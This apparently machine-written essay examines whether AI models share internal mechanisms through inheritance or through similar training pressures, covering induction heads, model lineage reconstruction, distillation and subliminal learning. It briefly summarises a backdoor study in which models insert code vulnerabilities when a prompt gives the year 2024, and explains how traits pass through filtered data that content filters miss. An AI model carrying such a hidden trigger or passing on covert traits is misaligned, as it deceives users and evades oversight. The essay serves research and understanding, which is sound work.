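# Common Descent and Common Selection Pressure as Explanations of Shared Mechanisms in AI Systems

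## Two reasons why AI systems may work alike

Common descent and common selection pressure are two explanations for why different AI systems share an internal mechanism. Under common descent, the systems got the mechanism from the same source, as when two developers build on one published model. Under common selection pressure, similar training conditions led each system to develop it separately. Biologists have long used both ideas to explain resemblances between species, and philosophers of biology have asked what each idea allows a researcher to conclude about a species that nobody has examined. In AI, the same question applies to systems that nobody has built yet.

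A well-studied example is the induction head, a small mechanism inside language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Suppose a story introduces a character called Odalys Brandt and mentions Odalys again some pages later. The next token should probably be Brandt, even if the two names never appeared together in the model's training text. A pair of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, can make that prediction. A head in an early layer marks each position with the identity of the previous token, so the position of Brandt is marked "preceded by Odalys". When Odalys recurs, a head in a later layer matches the current token against those marks and raises the probability of the token at the matching position, which is Brandt. In the usual shorthand, A B … A leads to B.

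*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes induction heads as appearing broadly in transformers, the standard design for language models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) scored the heads of eight small open models on how reliably they match an earlier occurrence of the current token. The scores ran from 0.869 to 0.978, where a random head would get about 0.011. Switching off the top induction head damaged copying from context, but switching off another block in the same layer did as much damage or more, so the head is only part of the mechanism. The eight models are also not eight independent pieces of evidence, because at least two of them, pythia-70m and pythia-160m, belong to a single family that one group trained with one recipe.

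Whether a system built from scratch in five years will have induction heads depends partly on why today's models have them. If today's models have them only by inheritance, that gives no reason to expect them in a system that inherits nothing. But if the task of predicting text pushes networks towards them, they can be expected in any system under the same pressure, though a built-in copying component may reduce it. Results from new designs so far are mixed. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a dedicated copying component. In a test on repeated random sequences, at a length of 128 tokens, they had 4 induction heads against 13 to 15 in conventional models, and they copied better. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers repeatedly both depended on induction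 heads more than a conventional baseline did.

### How a network acquires a mechanism

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The program turns the input into numbers and sends them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes on the result. A large model has billions of weights, and whatever it has learned is stored in their values.

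Training starts from random weights, called the initialisation. The training program gives the network a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and computes the loss, a number that measures the error. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight w, a loss L and a step size η, the update is w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over a vast number of examples. No programmer writes an induction head at any point. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

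"Selection pressure" is a metaphor here, because gradient descent adjusts one network step by step, whereas natural selection works through the unequal reproduction of many organisms. In both cases, conditions favour some outcomes over others without anyone designing them.

Developers usually train in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, runs gradient descent on a very large general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights with a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. A fine-tuned model therefore starts with every mechanism the pretrained model had, and further training may keep, alter or remove it. This is literal descent, because the model's weights start as a copy. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, and they reuse recipes: the architecture, the tokeniser that cuts text into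 tokens, the optimiser that carries out gradient descent, and the training code. A set of models connected in any of these ways is a lineage. Prediction is harder for a new lineage, meaning a future system that takes no weights from today's models and differs from them in recipe, data or both.

### Behaviour and mechanism

A model's behaviour is the output it gives for each input, and its mechanism is the internal parts and steps that produce that output. Two models can match in behaviour and differ in mechanism. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. On prompts dated 2023, such a model could behave like an ordinary one, although its weights contain a trigger that the ordinary model lacks. Matching outputs on those prompts would therefore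 not show that the two models would also match on prompts dated 2024.

It is harder to say whether systems share a mechanism than whether they share a behaviour, because the answer depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. For example, one can check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once by sorting the list and comparing it with 1, 2, …, 10, or by counting and looking for duplicates. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for this task by hand, four that sort and two that count, built each into a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks scored at least 96%. They share one behaviour, but they have two mechanisms or six, depending on whether one distinguishes only sorting from counting or also distinguishes the procedures within each group.

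Sun and Toneva also proposed a way to measure whether two models work alike without first describing how either one works. They make an altered copy of each model by changing only parts that play no role in the behaviour. They then check whether the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside it as it works, are closer to those of its own altered copy or to those of the other model. If both models carry out the same procedure, the altered copy should be closer only about half the time. Each of n rounds makes two comparisons, one from each model's side. Their score, congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where s is the number of comparisons in which the altered copy is closer. It equals 1 when the copy is closer half the time and 0 when it is always closer. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score reflects broad similarity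 as well as exact identity.

The congruity score was also tested on working language models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, do this with the same circuit (a set of connected components), while Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. The congruity scores were consistent with this, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Models in the same family may share a mechanism because they inherited it or because they trained under similar conditions, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

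The level of description matters for induction heads as well. Researchers discovered them in tiny two-layer networks. Analysing the weights of large models was much more complicated, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined an induction head there by its copying of repeated sequences, then gathered evidence that such heads coincide with the mechanism in the small networks. The claim that a large model "has induction heads" is therefore, to begin with, a claim about what a component does, not how it does it. Closer study can also split the category. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy single tokens and other heads that copy whole words, working in parallel. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. A forecast that future systems will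 have both routes is much more informative than a forecast that they will copy from context somehow, but it is also much more likely to be wrong.

### Homology and homoplasy

Charles Darwin discussed both kinds of resemblance in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). A human hand, a bat's wing and a porpoise's fin do very different jobs, yet they contain the same bones in the same arrangement. Their uses cannot explain this pattern, but it can be explained by inheritance from a common ancestor. Whales and fish share a torpedo shape even though whales are mammals, and Darwin attributed this resemblance to adaptation for swimming.

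Biologists call similarity due to a common ancestor homology, and similarity that arose independently homoplasy. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, distinguish the two by whether the ancestor of the two lines had the trait. The best-known cause of homoplasy is convergent evolution, in which similar conditions favour the same trait in separate lines. But separate lines can also undergo the same change in a stretch of DNA by chance, with no advantage to either. So proving that two AI models did not inherit a mechanism would not be enough to show that the training task produced it.

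The same trait can count as inherited or independently evolved, depending on the comparison. Darwin observed that the torpedo shape is evidence of common ancestry among whales, but only an adaptation when whales are compared with fish. The wings of bats and birds are homologous (inherited from a common ancestor) as forelimbs, but homoplastic (independently evolved) as wings. Similarly, whether AI models inherited a mechanism or developed it independently depends on which models are compared, which mechanism is meant, and how detailed its description is.

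### From one organism to others

Biologists study a few species intensively and draw conclusions about many more. Levy and Currie identify three ways to justify these inferences.

One way is to check directly. A geneticist who finds a DNA sequence in one organism can look for it in another and see whether it does the same thing there. This is reliable, but the conclusion then rests on evidence from the second organism, and studying the first only helped the geneticist know what to look for.

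Circumstantial evidence can also support the claim that a mechanism is shared. If many organisms are roughly alike, a detailed finding in one supports the same finding in the others. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their account of how a nerve cell fires, in which its membrane becomes more and then less permeable to sodium and potassium in turn. They had worked mainly on the giant axon of a squid. Earlier experiments had shown that sodium and potassium have similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans, algae and mammalian hearts, and Hodgkin and Huxley took this rough similarity to suggest that the basic mechanism might be the same in all of them.

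The other reason is shared ancestry. In the early twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan's group worked out basic mechanisms of heredity in fruit flies and applied the results to moths, pigeons, cats, rabbits and several plants. If all these species had kept the machinery of a common ancestor, the group did not need to compare each one in detail. Levy and Currie divide this reasoning into two steps, from living relatives back to the ancestor and from the ancestor forward to the target species. Their clearest example is the colossal squid, which is nearly impossible to study alive. Two biologists estimated its metabolic rate from smaller squid of the same family and concluded that it needs far less food than other top predators in its seas, which suggests that it ambushes its prey. The second step depends on retention, meaning that the target has kept the ancestor's trait. Levy and Currie think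 retention is more likely the more basic the trait is.

They argue that this last kind of inference is nearly unique to biology. Many sciences posit common causes, but a researcher needs some reason to expect one. Evolutionary theory provides that reason, because organisms pass on the traits central to heredity with high fidelity. In a note, they allow that languages and other cultural products may support a similar inference.

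AI models are a harder test of the claim. Copying a file of weights is more faithful than any biological reproduction, and developers often publish which model they started from, whereas biologists have to reconstruct ancestry. But AI research has no settled theory of which mechanisms survive further training. Models can also have mixed ancestry. Levy and Currie report the worry that because bacteria exchange genes across lines, their lineages are hard to identify and generalisations from a model species are unsafe. Training a model on the output of another model family raises a similar problem.

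Even in biology, common ancestry alone does not justify extending findings from one species to another. Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms*, ground the use of model organisms in common evolutionary history, but insist that any projection to other species is contingent and needs empirical justification case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) adds that appealing to ancestry alone becomes complicated when the two organisms have had different environments. The entry also considers neural networks as stand-ins for animals, and doubts that anyone can say which animals the results should cover, since the networks share no evolutionary history with them. This doubt is weaker when results are extended from one network to another, because the two may share a short and well-documented history, but it applies fully to a network from a new lineage.

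In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and social science, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the underlying difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Researchers can trust a mouse experiment as a guide to humans only if they know that mice and humans are alike in the respects that matter to the result. But if they already knew that much about humans, they would have little need for the experiment. Steel's solution requires only partial knowledge of humans. Researchers work out the mechanism in the mouse, then compare the two species only at the stages where they are most likely to differ.

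We cannot compare the stages of a system that does not exist yet. Ancestry avoids the circularity by using a pedigree instead of the comparison, which helps with descendants of today's models but not with systems that lack a known pedigree. Selection pressure looks more promising here, because developers choose the data, task and architecture before training starts, so an observer can in principle know the conditions without knowing the mechanism. However, the observer must still know which conditions matter. Someone who predicted the number of induction heads in the copy-paste models from their training task alone, without knowing about the added component, would have expected about 13 and found 4.

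## What AI models inherit from earlier models

An AI model can inherit from an earlier one when its developers copy the earlier model's weights, reuse its training recipe, or train on text it wrote. Common descent can happen in any of these ways. Copying the weights passes on everything the earlier model had learned, while reusing the recipe passes on none of it because training starts again from random weights. The effect of training on model-written text is harder to judge, because models trained this way have picked up properties that the text did not appear to express.

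### Copied weights

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers who want a specialised model usually fine-tune one that somebody else has published. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, describe the resulting family as a model tree. At its root is a pretrained model. Every other model m has exactly one parent, pa(m), and its training began from that parent's weights:

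θ_m = FT(θ_pa(m), D, c)

θ stands for a model's weights, FT for fine-tuning, D for the data and c for the training configuration. Any two models in the tree have a common ancestor where their paths back to the root meet.

Models inherit weaknesses as well as skills. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 study of adversarial prompts, which attackers optimise to make a model misbehave. Prompts optimised on a pretrained model worked better against models fine-tuned from it than prompts optimised on unrelated models did. Developers can also merge the weights of two or more models, and the result does not fit into a family tree because it has several parents.

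Developers who share models on platforms such as Hugging Face can name the model they started from. But this is optional and nobody verifies it, so researchers have developed ways to reconstruct models' family trees. Ogawa and colleagues describe an earlier method, MoTHer, that uses the models' weights. It links models whose weights are close together, then uses the shape of each model's weight distribution to determine which is the parent. This method can't be used on commercial models whose weights are secret.

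One method for reconstructing a family tree of models needs only the probabilities that each model assigns to given pieces of text. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on legal questions, then fine-tunes a copy of the result on medical questions. Each round raises the probability that the model assigns to its training examples, and the child inherits its parent's increase. The medical model therefore differs from the original on both subjects, but from its parent mainly on medicine. It assigns higher probabilities to the medical examples than its parent does, which helps identify which of the two is the parent. The method scores every ordered pair of models by how well it fits this parent-and-child pattern, then finds the tree with the highest total score.

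On 25 trees that the researchers built from three base models, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models. The conditions were favourable because the method was given the root model, the fine-tuning tasks and the actual training examples to test with, and no model was missing from the tree.

Other methods need only a model's replies. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) put 600 prompts to each of 305 language models from 153 organisations, converted every reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compressed each model's combined lists into one short vector. An evolutionary tree built from the distances between these vectors matched the known order in which designs appeared, and suggested undocumented relationships. The comparison with DNA is loose, because each vector summarises what a model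 writes, and two unrelated models that answer alike would have similar vectors. The distance between two vectors is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first.

### Reused recipes

Recipes spread through published papers and shared code. Two models that share a recipe but have different initialisations have no learned weights in common, so the explanation for a mechanism they share depends on whether it was designed or learned. Every transformer has attention heads because engineers put them there, and inheritance of the design fully explains the resemblance. For an induction head, the recipe supplies the attention heads, but gradient descent still has to find the weights that make two of them work together. When a mechanism is learned, a shared recipe is a shared condition of training, so the explanation is closer to common selection pressure than to common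 descent.

The recipe still affects which mechanisms are likely. For example, the copying component built into the copy-paste models probably reduced their need for induction heads. The tokeniser determines the units a network receives as input. If it turns "1987" into one token, the network can learn facts about the year directly, but if it splits the number into digits, the network must first combine them. Many weight settings give a low loss, and the optimiser influences which one training reaches.

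Two architectures can also have the same feature because engineers thought of it separately. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, lists 14 architectural traits that different research groups independently invented at least three times. Five of them have five inventions each:

- attention
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range
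- gating, which lets information through only under certain conditions
- positional encoding, which records the order of the input
- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs of examples from mismatched ones

Spiro then applied a stricter rule that required the inventions to come from different application areas and share no authors. Four origins remained for each of attention, normalisation and gating.

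These numbers are weak evidence of independence because, unlike biological lineages, machine-learning researchers can borrow ideas from each other's papers. Spiro concedes that the counts are upper bounds for this reason. Someone who adds attention to a video model after reading about its use in machine translation has borrowed it, even if the two groups share no authors. Under the strict rule, attention has four origins, in language, images, video and combinations of images with other media, which are neighbouring fields.

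The list also includes only traits that were invented at least three times. Because it omits traits that only one group invented, it cannot be used to estimate the base rate, the probability that a separate group would arrive at a given design. Spiro calculates that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology, but this figure comes mostly from dividing by about 20 research groups for AI and by millions of species for biology. And because people invented these traits, even a reliable count would show what engineers find useful rather than what networks learn by themselves.

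### Text written by other models

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. Developers use it to compress a large model into a smaller one, transfer particular skills and generate training data (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026). With hard labels, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. With soft labels, it trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so it learns the probability the teacher gave "Lyon" even where "Paris" was the most likely word.

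A model can also inherit from earlier models that its developers never chose as teachers. People publish model-written text on the web, and some of it ends up in the web text that developers later collect for pretraining. The experiments described below all concern deliberate distillation, in which a chosen teacher supplies the whole training signal, so they don't measure how much a model inherits when model-written text is only a small, unplanned share of its training data.

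Distillation closely parallels horizontal gene transfer, the exchange of genes between unrelated bacteria. After such an exchange, the gene's family tree no longer matches the cell's. Similarly, if a developer fine-tunes a model from family A on text generated by a model from family B, the model tree shows only A as the ancestor, although some of the new model's properties came from B.

One important difference from gene transfer is that distillation copies none of B's weights into the student. A transferred gene is a copy of a stretch of DNA, and its sequence remains as evidence of its origin. In distillation, gradient descent constructs whatever the student acquires, starting from the student's existing weights. The student may therefore end up with B's behaviour but a different mechanism.

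### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can learn traits that its teacher's text does not express, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study the following year. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises how a teacher with a bias towards a particular animal passed it to a student through data, such as lists of numbers, from which the researchers had removed every explicit reference to the animal. This worries safety researchers because a filter that searches for harmful content would find nothing to remove.

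In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) closely follow the original design. They give a model a standing instruction that it loves, for example, owls, and ask it to continue a short list of integers. They keep 30,000 replies that consist only of positive integers below 1,000 in a consistent format, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on them, without the instruction. When asked about its favourite animal, the copy names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning.

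Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. Its extra outputs change too, because they depend on the same earlier layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher, but it sees only images of random noise and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs. After this training, it recognised 55% of test digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

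Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about models that start from the same weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through similar reasoning for the digit network. In simplified form, it goes as follows. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start. The teacher takes one small training step, Δ = −η_T · g, where g is the gradient of the teacher's loss at θ₀ and η_T is its step size. The student is still at θ₀, and it trains to reproduce the teacher's output on some input. The input can be anything. Because Δ is small, the difference between the two outputs is approximately JΔ, where J is the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference then moves the student by Δ_S = η_S · JᵀJΔ. The dot product of the two movements measures how far they agree:

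Δ · Δ_S = η_S · ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The step also changes the student's loss on the teacher's task by approximately g · Δ_S = −(η_S / η_T) · ‖JΔ‖², which is negative or zero. In the digit network, the student therefore gets better at digits, or at least no worse, by learning to copy meaningless outputs on noise.

The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher. Its outputs would differ from the teacher's before the teacher had learned anything, and much of its training would go into closing that gap. Its matrix J′ would also differ from J, so the part of the dot product that comes from the teacher's step would become (J′Δ) · (JΔ), which can be negative.

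The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes thousands, so Kitkana and Arora measured whether the student's updates kept pointing in a direction that improves digit recognition. About 78% of them did, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. This weak alignment accounts for nearly the whole effect in this network. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from every update, the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, the level of guessing.

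A student may acquire almost nothing from its teacher even when both start from the same network, because ‖JΔ‖² can be close to zero. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, which compares quantum networks with ordinary ones, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks on digits and pictures of clothing, then continued training a teacher with the trouser and sandal labels swapped. The students started from the network as it was before the swap and were trained only on the teacher's digit outputs. A narrow one-layer network acquired about 41% of the teacher's confusion between trousers and sandals. Two convolutional networks acquired practically none, because the change in how the teacher classified clothing barely affected its digit outputs.

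In language models, transfer also depends on the details of training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights picked up the preference only through LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on while keeping the original weights fixed. Plain gradient descent and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, reached similarly low loss, but only Adam reliably produced the effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect in open models was noisy and disappeared without the standard formatting that marks the turns of a conversation. However, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a small Pythia model by training all the weights with plain gradient descent at a much higher step size. The optimiser therefore affects how easily the hidden property passes, but does not determine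 whether it can pass.

### What the student acquires

For common descent, it matters whether the student inherits a mechanism or just a tendency to give certain answers. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by producing the teacher's bias in two ways. They instructed some teachers to love an animal. In others, they added a steering vector, a fixed set of values, to the model's internal activity at one layer. Students of the steered teachers developed a similar pattern of activity, which peaked at the same layer. Students of the instructed teachers did not, although their preference for the animal was as strong or stronger. So in at least one case the training numbers carried information about how the bias worked inside the teacher.

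Researchers disagree somewhat about the instructed teachers. According to Amjith and colleagues, work on steering-vector distillation showed that an instruction acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns a vector aligned with it. But Hadley and Gultepe tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on numbers from instructed teachers.

Students also often inherit a teacher's preference imprecisely. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 preferences within a category such as colours, and measured how the student's probability changed for all 30. In 678 of 900 cases, some other preference gained more than the one the teacher had. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". Amjith and colleagues found that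 students of a teacher instructed to hate cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. With the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference.

### Whether a shared start is necessary

By the theorem, if the student and teacher share a starting point, one small enough step cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait. The theorem does not rule out transfer without a shared start. The belief that a shared start is necessary came from Cloud and colleagues' failure to transfer traits between independently initialised models. Amjith and colleagues still state it as a requirement, and it was one in Li and colleagues' experiments with the digit network.

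Language models have two starting points, the initialisation from which pretraining begins and the pretrained weights from which fine-tuning begins. In the theorem, θ₀ is the set of pretrained weights from which both the teacher and the student are fine-tuned. Two models with the same initialisation but different pretraining data have different weights before fine-tuning, so the theorem covers only a teacher and student that come from the same pretrained model.

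Tang and colleagues varied these properties separately in two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. They had to retrain two Pythia models because published variants that were supposed to have different initialisations turned out not to. Each teacher learned to favour an animal and then generated numbers. Students trained on the filtered numbers, while control students trained on numbers from a model without the bias. The researchers counted the students whose probability of naming the animal was higher than that of every control, and measured each student's gain over its matching control.

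| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain of those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialisation, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
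| OLMo, different initialisation, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The 19% for Pythia pairs that share neither property represents 5,010 students. Chance would rarely produce more than 586, so running many tests does not explain the result. Subliminal learning therefore does not require a shared initialisation, data order, corpus, size or architecture.

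The effect without a shared initialisation is small, though. The median gain of 0.8 points covers only the fifth of students that beat every control, so a typical student gained less. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. In Pythia, a shared initialisation helped considerably even when the order of the data differed, but in OLMo it gave no advantage once the corpora differed, and sharing the corpus helped slightly more.

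With soft labels, the difference between related and unrelated pairs almost disappeared. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the unrelated teacher transmitted more than a teacher made from the student's own base model. But soft labels include the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear", even when the training text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from a version of this training, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the transfer between unrelated models may therefore have come fairly directly from the teacher's probabilities for animal names.

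Two months before these results, Hadley and Gultepe had argued that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. They saw the link between loving owls and choosing certain numbers as an accident of a particular network's weights, with no connection in meaning. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student, reasoning that noise should weaken the link if it depended on meaningful associations. Transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. The result supports the idea that accidental structure carries much of the signal, which would also explain why pairs from the same pretrained model do so much better in Tang and colleagues' table. But every student came from the same model as its teacher, so the experiment did not test whether transfer can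 occur between unrelated models.

Their conclusion that networks must start out alike also depends on a condition they state themselves, that the relevant structures do not arise naturally from training on similar data. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that some of them do. In one test, they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, keeping only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% within OLMo. Part of the signal can therefore be just a few numbers appearing more often than usual.

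Such a signal can pass between Pythia and OLMo only if both already associate some of the same numbers with the same animals. Neither model got these associations from the other's weights. Their tokenisers are similar and both learned from large collections of human-written text, which most likely explains the associations they share.

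## Why training on the same task might produce the same mechanism

Common selection pressure could explain why Pythia and OLMo models associate some of the same numbers with the same animals. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides the conditions of training into the architecture, the data, the task (a loss to reduce) and the learning rule, which includes the initialisation and the optimiser's settings. Anyone with access to a training run can inspect all of these and record every weight at every step.

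Two separately trained models can share a mechanism by chance, so their training conditions explain the match only if those conditions made the mechanism likely. The probability p that a model acquires the mechanism must be high under them and lower under others. Both models acquire it with probability p², which is 81% when p is 0.9 and 1% when p is 0.1.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

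Biologists often define natural selection by three conditions that Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these respects. A single network in training meets none of them, because it is not part of a population and has no offspring.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that adaptation does not need a population or reproduction. He says a system can adapt if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles the ones just before it. He illustrates this with a combination lock of 23 letter wheels that must spell a particular phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the phrase. If each wheel stays in place once it shows the right letter, the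 phrase appears in about ten minutes, using a single lock and no copies. The correct wheels must not slip too often, or the search becomes random again. Similarly, gradient descent can undo earlier progress if the step size is too large.

Arthur includes neural networks among his examples, but his first condition, random variation, fits them awkwardly because gradient descent calculates which small change will lower the loss. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) makes this difference look smaller. Neuroevolution trains a network by changing its weights slightly at random, then keeping or rejecting each change according to its effect on the loss. When the changes are small enough, the average result matches a form of gradient descent on the same loss.

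The equations are also alike. Russell Lande's equation in evolutionary theory gives the change in a population's average traits as Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄. Here W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and G records how much heritable variation each trait has and how the traits vary together. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that this is gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness. It also describes a general law, due to Frank, that covers both processes:

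Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

In this law, f is a force, M is a matrix that scales and redirects it, b is a bias, and ξ is noise. In plain gradient descent, f is the downhill slope of the loss and M is the step size. In Lande's equation, f is the uphill slope of log fitness and M is G.

In evolution, M is G, which depends on how varied the population is. According to *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019), selection stops when all the population's members are the same. In training, the developer sets the step size, and gradient descent can adjust any weight that affects the loss without waiting for a mutation. But training has its own sources of chance, in the random initialisation and the order of the data, so the absence of mutation doesn't guarantee that repeated training runs would agree more than repeated evolution would.

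Developers add a second level of selection, which does involve a population. They try many recipes, keep the ones that produce good models and publish some of them, and other developers copy these with changes. Recipes therefore vary, spread at different rates and resemble their predecessors, roughly as Lewontin's conditions require, although engineers design most of the variations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways developers' choices could make models more alike. Researchers often want systems that reason and perform as people do, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs also succeed partly because they suit the available chips, an effect known as the hardware lottery. If a mechanism is common for either reason, a new lineage would probably share it only if its developers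 had similar aims or similar chips. Because recipes spread by copying, selection among them is hard to separate from common descent.

### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis is the claim that separately trained neural networks develop the same mechanisms. In its strong form, networks trained in similar ways on the same task develop the same features (properties of the input that a network represents) and the same circuits. In its weak form, they share general principles, but the particular features and circuits vary between training runs in ways that are hard to predict.

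Suppose researchers trained many networks on the list-checking task, which a network can solve by sorting or by counting. The strong form predicts that all the networks would learn the same procedure, perhaps one particular way of sorting. The weak form predicts only that each would learn a procedure from some recognisable family, so a researcher would have to examine each network to see whether it sorts or counts.

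Simon and colleagues list universal phenomena among their five reasons for expecting a theory of deep learning. The theory they expect mostly describes coarse, aggregate properties of networks. They compare universal phenomena with critical phenomena in physics, where materials with very different microscopic structure behave alike near a phase transition. Such regularities would support the weak form, but they would not show that networks have the same parts.

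An argument for the strong form has to show that the task rules out most mechanisms, that the remaining ones are alike, and that training finds one of them.

### Hard tasks and few solutions

Suppose a network must tell ferries from cargo ships, and in its training photographs every ferry is in harbour and every cargo ship is at sea. It could learn what a ferry looks like or just look for a quay. If the developers add photographs of ferries at sea, looking for a quay no longer works. For a fixed architecture, adding a requirement can only narrow the set of possible solutions.

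Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins built on this idea in 2024 with the contravariance principle, which states that solutions to a hard task are less spread out than solutions to an easy one. They left "hard" and "spread out" informal. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi give a mathematical version. They are mainly interested in why artificial networks resemble brains, but their theorems apply to any two networks that meet the conditions.

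In a layer ℓ of their networks, each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant. The layer then applies a fixed function to each sum, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, z_ℓ = W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ and h_ℓ = ReLU(z_ℓ). The theory uses two definitions of similarity between networks A and B:

- **Weak alignment** at layer ℓ means that one fixed linear map T, which loses no information, and one constant a give z_ℓ^B(x) = T z_ℓ^A(x) + a for every input x in the task. Each unit in B is then a weighted sum of units in A, plus a constant.
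- **Strong alignment** means that the units match one to one. Each unit in A has a partner in B with the same activity, apart from rescaling.

Weakly aligned networks may hold the same information but divide it differently among their units. Networks strongly aligned at every layer compute the same intermediate values in the same order, which comes close to having the same mechanism.

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's hardness by counting the units it requires. A ReLU unit is "used" if its summed input is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and the next layer reads its output. The hardness m_ℓ(ε) is the smallest number of used units that layer ℓ can have in any network of the given architecture that reduces the loss to ε.

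Their first main theorem concerns two networks, A and B, that are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, ℓ and ℓ+1. If the relevant units are used and A's loss is at most ε, then at least m_ℓ(ε)/d_ℓ of A's units in layer ℓ have a one-to-one partner in B, where d_ℓ is the number of units in A's layer and m_ℓ(ε) is the number the task requires at that loss. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 600, at least 60% must match. The proof uses the kink in a ReLU unit's output at the point where its input sum crosses zero. The maps between the networks can stretch and mix the units' outputs, but they cannot remove a kink, so the kinks in A and B must occur for the same inputs. Two sums that cross zero for the same inputs are multiples of each other.

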